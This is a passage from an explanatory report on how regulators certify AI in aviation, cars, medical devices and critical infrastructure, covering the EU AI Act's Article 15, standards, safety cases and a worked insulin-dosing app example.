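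1. Engineers define the domain, for example daylight landings with at least 5 kilometres of visibility.
2. They derive requirements for the data, such as how many images must show wet runways or low sun.
3. They check that the images have correct labels and represent the domain, and keep the test images separate from the training images.
4. They train the network and test it on images it has not seen, including damaged and unusual ones.
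5. They confirm that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained, since converting it for smaller hardware can change its answers.
6. They test the complete system against the original requirements.

An engineer can therefore trace "must work on wet runways" to a set of images and a test result, but not to any weights. This is a sensible but weaker replacement. A domain described by six conditions with ten levels each already has a million combinations, and the network may be sensitive to a seventh condition that nobody listed.

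EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) says that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA has also drafted guidance on more advanced automation, where the human may not be present.

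The SAE and EUROCAE committee has been writing a detailed standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) describes the development process at its core. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists supporting reports due as late as June 2027, including one on gaps in the standard for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Even after publication, the authorities must accept the standard as a way of complying with their rules before it can settle what counts as evidence.

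### Cars: the safety case

Car makers have two established safety standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 deals with hazards when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI. Under it, engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, manage the data, analyse the remaining errors and assemble an argument that the risk is acceptable. The document sets no maximum error rate. It is a preliminary standard, which ISO must convert into a full one or withdraw within six years.

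UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, is built around the safety case. Philip Koopman, the critic of bootstrapping, led its drafting, and the third edition came out in 2023. The standard lists many topics that the case must either address or explain why they do not apply. It also requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe any particular test or design.

The company must also choose indicators that would show if part of its argument had stopped being true. If the case relies on the car detecting 99.9% of pedestrians at 50 metres, the company must measure that rate on the road. A fall to 99% would mean the argument no longer holds, even if the cars have not hit anyone. Compliance is voluntary in the US.

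On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules based on the safety case, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two texts. The first, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The second also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

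In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. That was probably too early for Regulation 185, since countries normally have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the drafts relied less on strict tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. The rules still require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

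Regulators can make that benchmark precise for a single situation. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, describes a model driver who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger when another car cuts in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. At 30 metres per second, this driver's car travels about 35 metres before it starts to slow down. The automated system should avoid any collision that the model driver could have avoided.

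Nobody can test before launch whether a system meets the benchmark for driving as a whole. Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to settle whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, and a new manufacturer has no such record. The authority will have to judge an argument built from scenarios, simulations and comparisons. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, reasonably treats the rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

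### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Most AI medical devices reach the US market because their makers show that the devices are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence is often a test on past patients' data, which helps explain why so few of these devices have trials that measured patient outcomes.

The FDA has an unusually practical way of dealing with updates. Since a law of December 2022, it can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker may then carry out the planned changes without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

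- a description of the changes, such as retraining a bleed detector on scans from another manufacturer's scanners
- a protocol that states which data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and what result the new version must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

A change outside the plan, such as using the bleed detector to find tumours, would need a new application. A Common Criteria certificate covers only one version of a product. Medical regulation is a better model for AI on this point, because the approved test provides new evidence when an update makes the old evidence obsolete.

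Passing the test is weaker evidence of accuracy if the maker has made many attempts. Suppose a version that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker trains 20 such versions and tests each on different patients, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Reusing the same patients creates another problem, because the maker can gradually tune the model to them. The FDA could reduce both problems by requiring makers to report every attempt and to use new data for the final test.

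### Critical infrastructure: keeping AI away from the valve

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. In December 2025, cyber agencies from seven countries, led by those of the US and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way for the system to fail safely. They also warn that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such systems.

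Much of the advice concerns architecture. A water company might copy pump readings over a one-way connection to an AI on a separate network. The AI can predict that a bearing will fail, and an engineer decides what to do. An attacker who takes over the model can then produce bad advice but cannot use the model to open a valve.

This is a strong argument about one route to harm, and it holds whatever the model has learned. It does much less to protect against an engineer who accepts a recommendation without checking it after seeing 999 good ones. The principles are voluntary and include no failure rate or certificate, so two operators could both follow them and run very different risks.

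### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers all these sectors to some extent. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it has one of a list of sensitive uses, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is itself such a product. The obligations for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. These are the current arrangements:

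| Product or use | How the Act applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity, gas and water supply or road traffic | directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | directly, together with medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | through new requirements in machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and cars | mostly through their own laws, which have to take the Act's requirements into account | set by those laws |

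EASA's work on learning assurance belongs in the last row. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists responding to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as the first aim of the agency's rules.

A company can keep selling a model that is already on the market when the obligations start, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to release a device in July 2028 and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer.

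### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk AI system to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The maker must state the system's accuracy, and the metric used, in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and withstand outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, such as by poisoning its training data or giving it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

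Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists requirements that must be judged in context, such as whether a system's accuracy suits its intended use and whether its robustness tests were thorough. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The duty to publish accuracy figures may be the most useful part. It could reveal differences like those between the Stockholm bleed detectors, which were not apparent from their clearances. But each maker chooses its own test patients, so the figures will be hard to compare unless a standard sets the test method.

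*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use "robustness" when discussing changes in a model's output, whether accidents or attacks cause them. The Act puts attacks under cybersecurity instead. Fog that hides a stop sign from a camera is a robustness problem under the Act, while a sticker put on the sign to fool the camera is a cybersecurity problem. This distinction limits what a security certificate can do for a company.

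### What a cybersecurity certificate is worth

Under Article 42(2), authorities must presume that a system with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only "in so far as" the certificate covers them (as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42*). The presumption does not extend to accuracy or to robustness against conditions such as fog, so it gives no assurance that a product with a secure connection sends the right dose.

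Even for cybersecurity, the presumption is currently narrow. The EU has adopted only one such scheme since 2019, based on the Common Criteria, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*. If a vendor's security target covers encryption and access control but not poisoned training data, it must show by other means that it has dealt with poisoning.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, provides a second route. A product that complies with it can also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if its declaration of conformity covers them. The 2026 amendments repeated this existing rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. But the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own security rules, so many products whose failure can kill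 people cannot use this route.

Article 42(2) borrows from security in the right way, because it treats a certificate as evidence only for the claims the certificate covers. Buyers may be less careful, and a hospital could easily read "certified for cybersecurity under EU law" as a statement about the whole product.

### One finished standard

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden is then on the authorities to prove that the product does not comply.

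The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. They published the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026, and following it has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, describes the rest as still under development.

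EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. Experts can agree on such procedures without agreeing on how accurate a bleed detector should be. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) compares AI with food safety, where a standard can limit how much lead a food may contain because the field has long experience with its products. Pouget and colleagues think the AI standards are unlikely to set similar numerical limits, because the Act covers such varied systems, and expect the standards to rely on expert judgment instead.

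The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has at least been through public consultation, which Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), closed on 15 July. It covers security problems specific to AI and leaves out conventional ones. According to the summary in StandICT's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard will provide objective criteria for decisions about technical solutions. Many published defences have failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked, so those criteria will be worth little unless they require testing with adaptive attacks.

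To save time, CEN and CENELEC skipped some of the usual stages and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced a request for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is well founded, because these committees largely decide what evidence authorities will have to accept, and Pouget and colleagues note that confidentiality rules forbid the experts to reveal their discussions.

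### Five things a regulator could demand

The sector rules combine five basic policies in different proportions. Each can establish something different, and a company that wants approval without the effort can try to get around any of them:

| Policy | What it can show | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand proof | A precisely stated property holds in every case that meets the assumptions | Prove an easy property, or leave the difficult code outside the verification boundary |
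| Set a failure rate | Failures are rarer than a limit in situations like those tested | Choose easy cases, define failure narrowly, or retest until a version passes |
| Prescribe a process | The company took steps that usually prevent mistakes | Produce the documents without doing the thinking |
| Require an architecture | Certain errors by the model cannot lead to certain harms | Set a guard's limits so wide that it never acts, or appoint a supervisor who has no time to disagree |
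| Require an independently challenged case | Competent people tried to refute the argument and failed | Hire a friendly assessor, or bury the weak points in a very long document |

Requiring proof for every part of a system would keep out useful products. Nobody can prove that a network recognises bleeding, but the best of the Stockholm products found about as many bleeds as the on-call radiologist, and perhaps more. It is reasonable to require proof for parts that have a specification, such as a dose limit or a signature check on an update.

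Of the five, only a failure rate shows the public how much harm to expect. Regulators should require one wherever testing can support it, with the margin of error and a description of the tested cases. For the rarest failures, the same requirement would encourage pretence, because a company that must claim 10^-9 but can test only to 10^-5 will find some calculation to justify the claim.

Supporters of process-based standards can point to aviation, where DO-178C mostly prescribes a process and Bloomfield and Rushby report that faulty verification has caused no modern aircraft accident. But that record comes from code that engineers could read and trace, and learning assurance has no comparable record yet. Compliance with EN 18286 is even weaker evidence about a product, since a well-organised company can still train an inaccurate model.

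Architecture works best where harm has to pass through a narrow point that a guard can control, such as a valve or a payment, and it helps least when the system gives advice.

A safety case that has been independently challenged can include all the other kinds of evidence, and it should show which claims lack evidence. But safety cases have failed. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had prepared a safety case in the years before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the dangers behind the fire, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The manufacturer had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had not examined the work properly.

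Someone other than the manufacturer should therefore choose and pay the assessors, as with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, because working for a separate company does not make them independent enough. They should look for reasons why the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby call such reasons defeaters, and want the case to record how the company dealt with each one. Regulators should publish the main claims, the evidence and the doubts that remain, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

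For AI whose failure can kill, the best policy is probably to require a case of this kind and use the other four policies within it. These cases would be expensive and few assessors are qualified, so regulators could require them only for the most dangerous products and accept a prescribed process with published failure rates for the rest.

### An AI that recommends insulin

A phone app might help adults with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, decide how much to inject. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and the user photographs each meal. A learned model estimates the carbohydrate in the meal, and the app recommends a dose. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, and too much can make someone unconscious within hours.

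Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, or lowers glucose by 2 millimoles per litre. Before a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the user's glucose is 10 and the target is 6. One unit from an earlier injection is still active. The right dose is

60/10 + (10 − 6)/2 − 1 = 7 units.

If the model wrongly estimates that the meal has 90 grams, the app recommends 10 units. In theory, the three extra units would lower the user's glucose by another 6, from the target to zero, though the user would be in serious danger long before it reached zero.

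Engineers can put a simple guard after the model and prove that the app never recommends more than a maximum set by the user's doctor. If the maximum is 12 units, the proof holds, but the guard still allows the dangerous dose of 10. A stricter guard could block any dose more than 30% above the user's usual dose for that meal. If the usual dose is 7 units, it would block the 10 units, but it would also block a larger dose that is correct for a birthday dinner.

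Trials can show whether such software works on average. Nimri, Battelino and colleagues reported a trial in 2020 of 108 insulin pump users aged 10 to 21. For six months, either a program or specialist doctors adjusted each person's pump settings. The program's group spent 50.2% of the time in the target glucose range and the doctors' group 51.6%, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Nobody in the program's group had a severe diabetes-related event, but with about 54 people in that group, the true risk could still have been as high as one in 18.

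To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous overdose in a million recommendations, the maker would need about 3 million recommendations without a failure. A thousand users who each received three a day would take 1,000 days to provide them. Even with only one dangerous recommendation in a million, 100,000 such users would receive about 110 a year. A simulator could cover 3 million meals much faster, and in 2008 the FDA accepted one in place of animal tests for automated insulin delivery. But a simulator of the body cannot be used to measure how often the model misjudges a real photograph.

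Security needs its own evidence. In 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could wirelessly change the settings of certain insulin pumps, and that Medtronic, their maker, could not adequately patch them.

The safety case for the app might contain these claims:

| Claim | Strongest evidence available | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The app never recommends more than the doctor's maximum | formal proof of the guard, for every input | that the maximum is right today, and that a dose below it is safe |
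| The app recommends no insulin when the sensor reads below 4 | formal proof of the guard | that the sensor reading is correct |
| The app calculates the dose correctly from the carbohydrate estimate | formal proof of the formula's code | that the estimate and the user's personal settings are correct |
| The model estimates carbohydrate well enough | test on weighed meals photographed by ordinary users | accuracy for unfamiliar foods, hidden sugar and poor photographs |
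| Users' glucose control is at least as good as with their usual method | randomised trial | the effect on other kinds of patient, and the rate of rare harm |
| Fewer than one recommendation in a million is a dangerous overdose | monitored use by a growing number of people | the claim itself at launch, and again after each major update |
| Nobody can alter the readings or install a false update | verified cryptography, a security certificate and independent attacks | resistance to stolen keys, new attacks and flaws outside the certified boundary |
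| Users notice when a recommendation is wrong | study with deliberately planted errors | whether they still check after a year of good advice |
| A retrained model is no worse than the old one | test set out in an approved change plan, on new data | that it has no new rare failures |

A regulator who saw this table would know that the claim about overdoses has very little support at launch. The regulator could limit the first release to a thousand adults who already know how to count carbohydrates, and require the app to show its estimate before it recommends a dose. A user who sees "90 grams" for a meal that contains about 60 could then correct the estimate before injecting.
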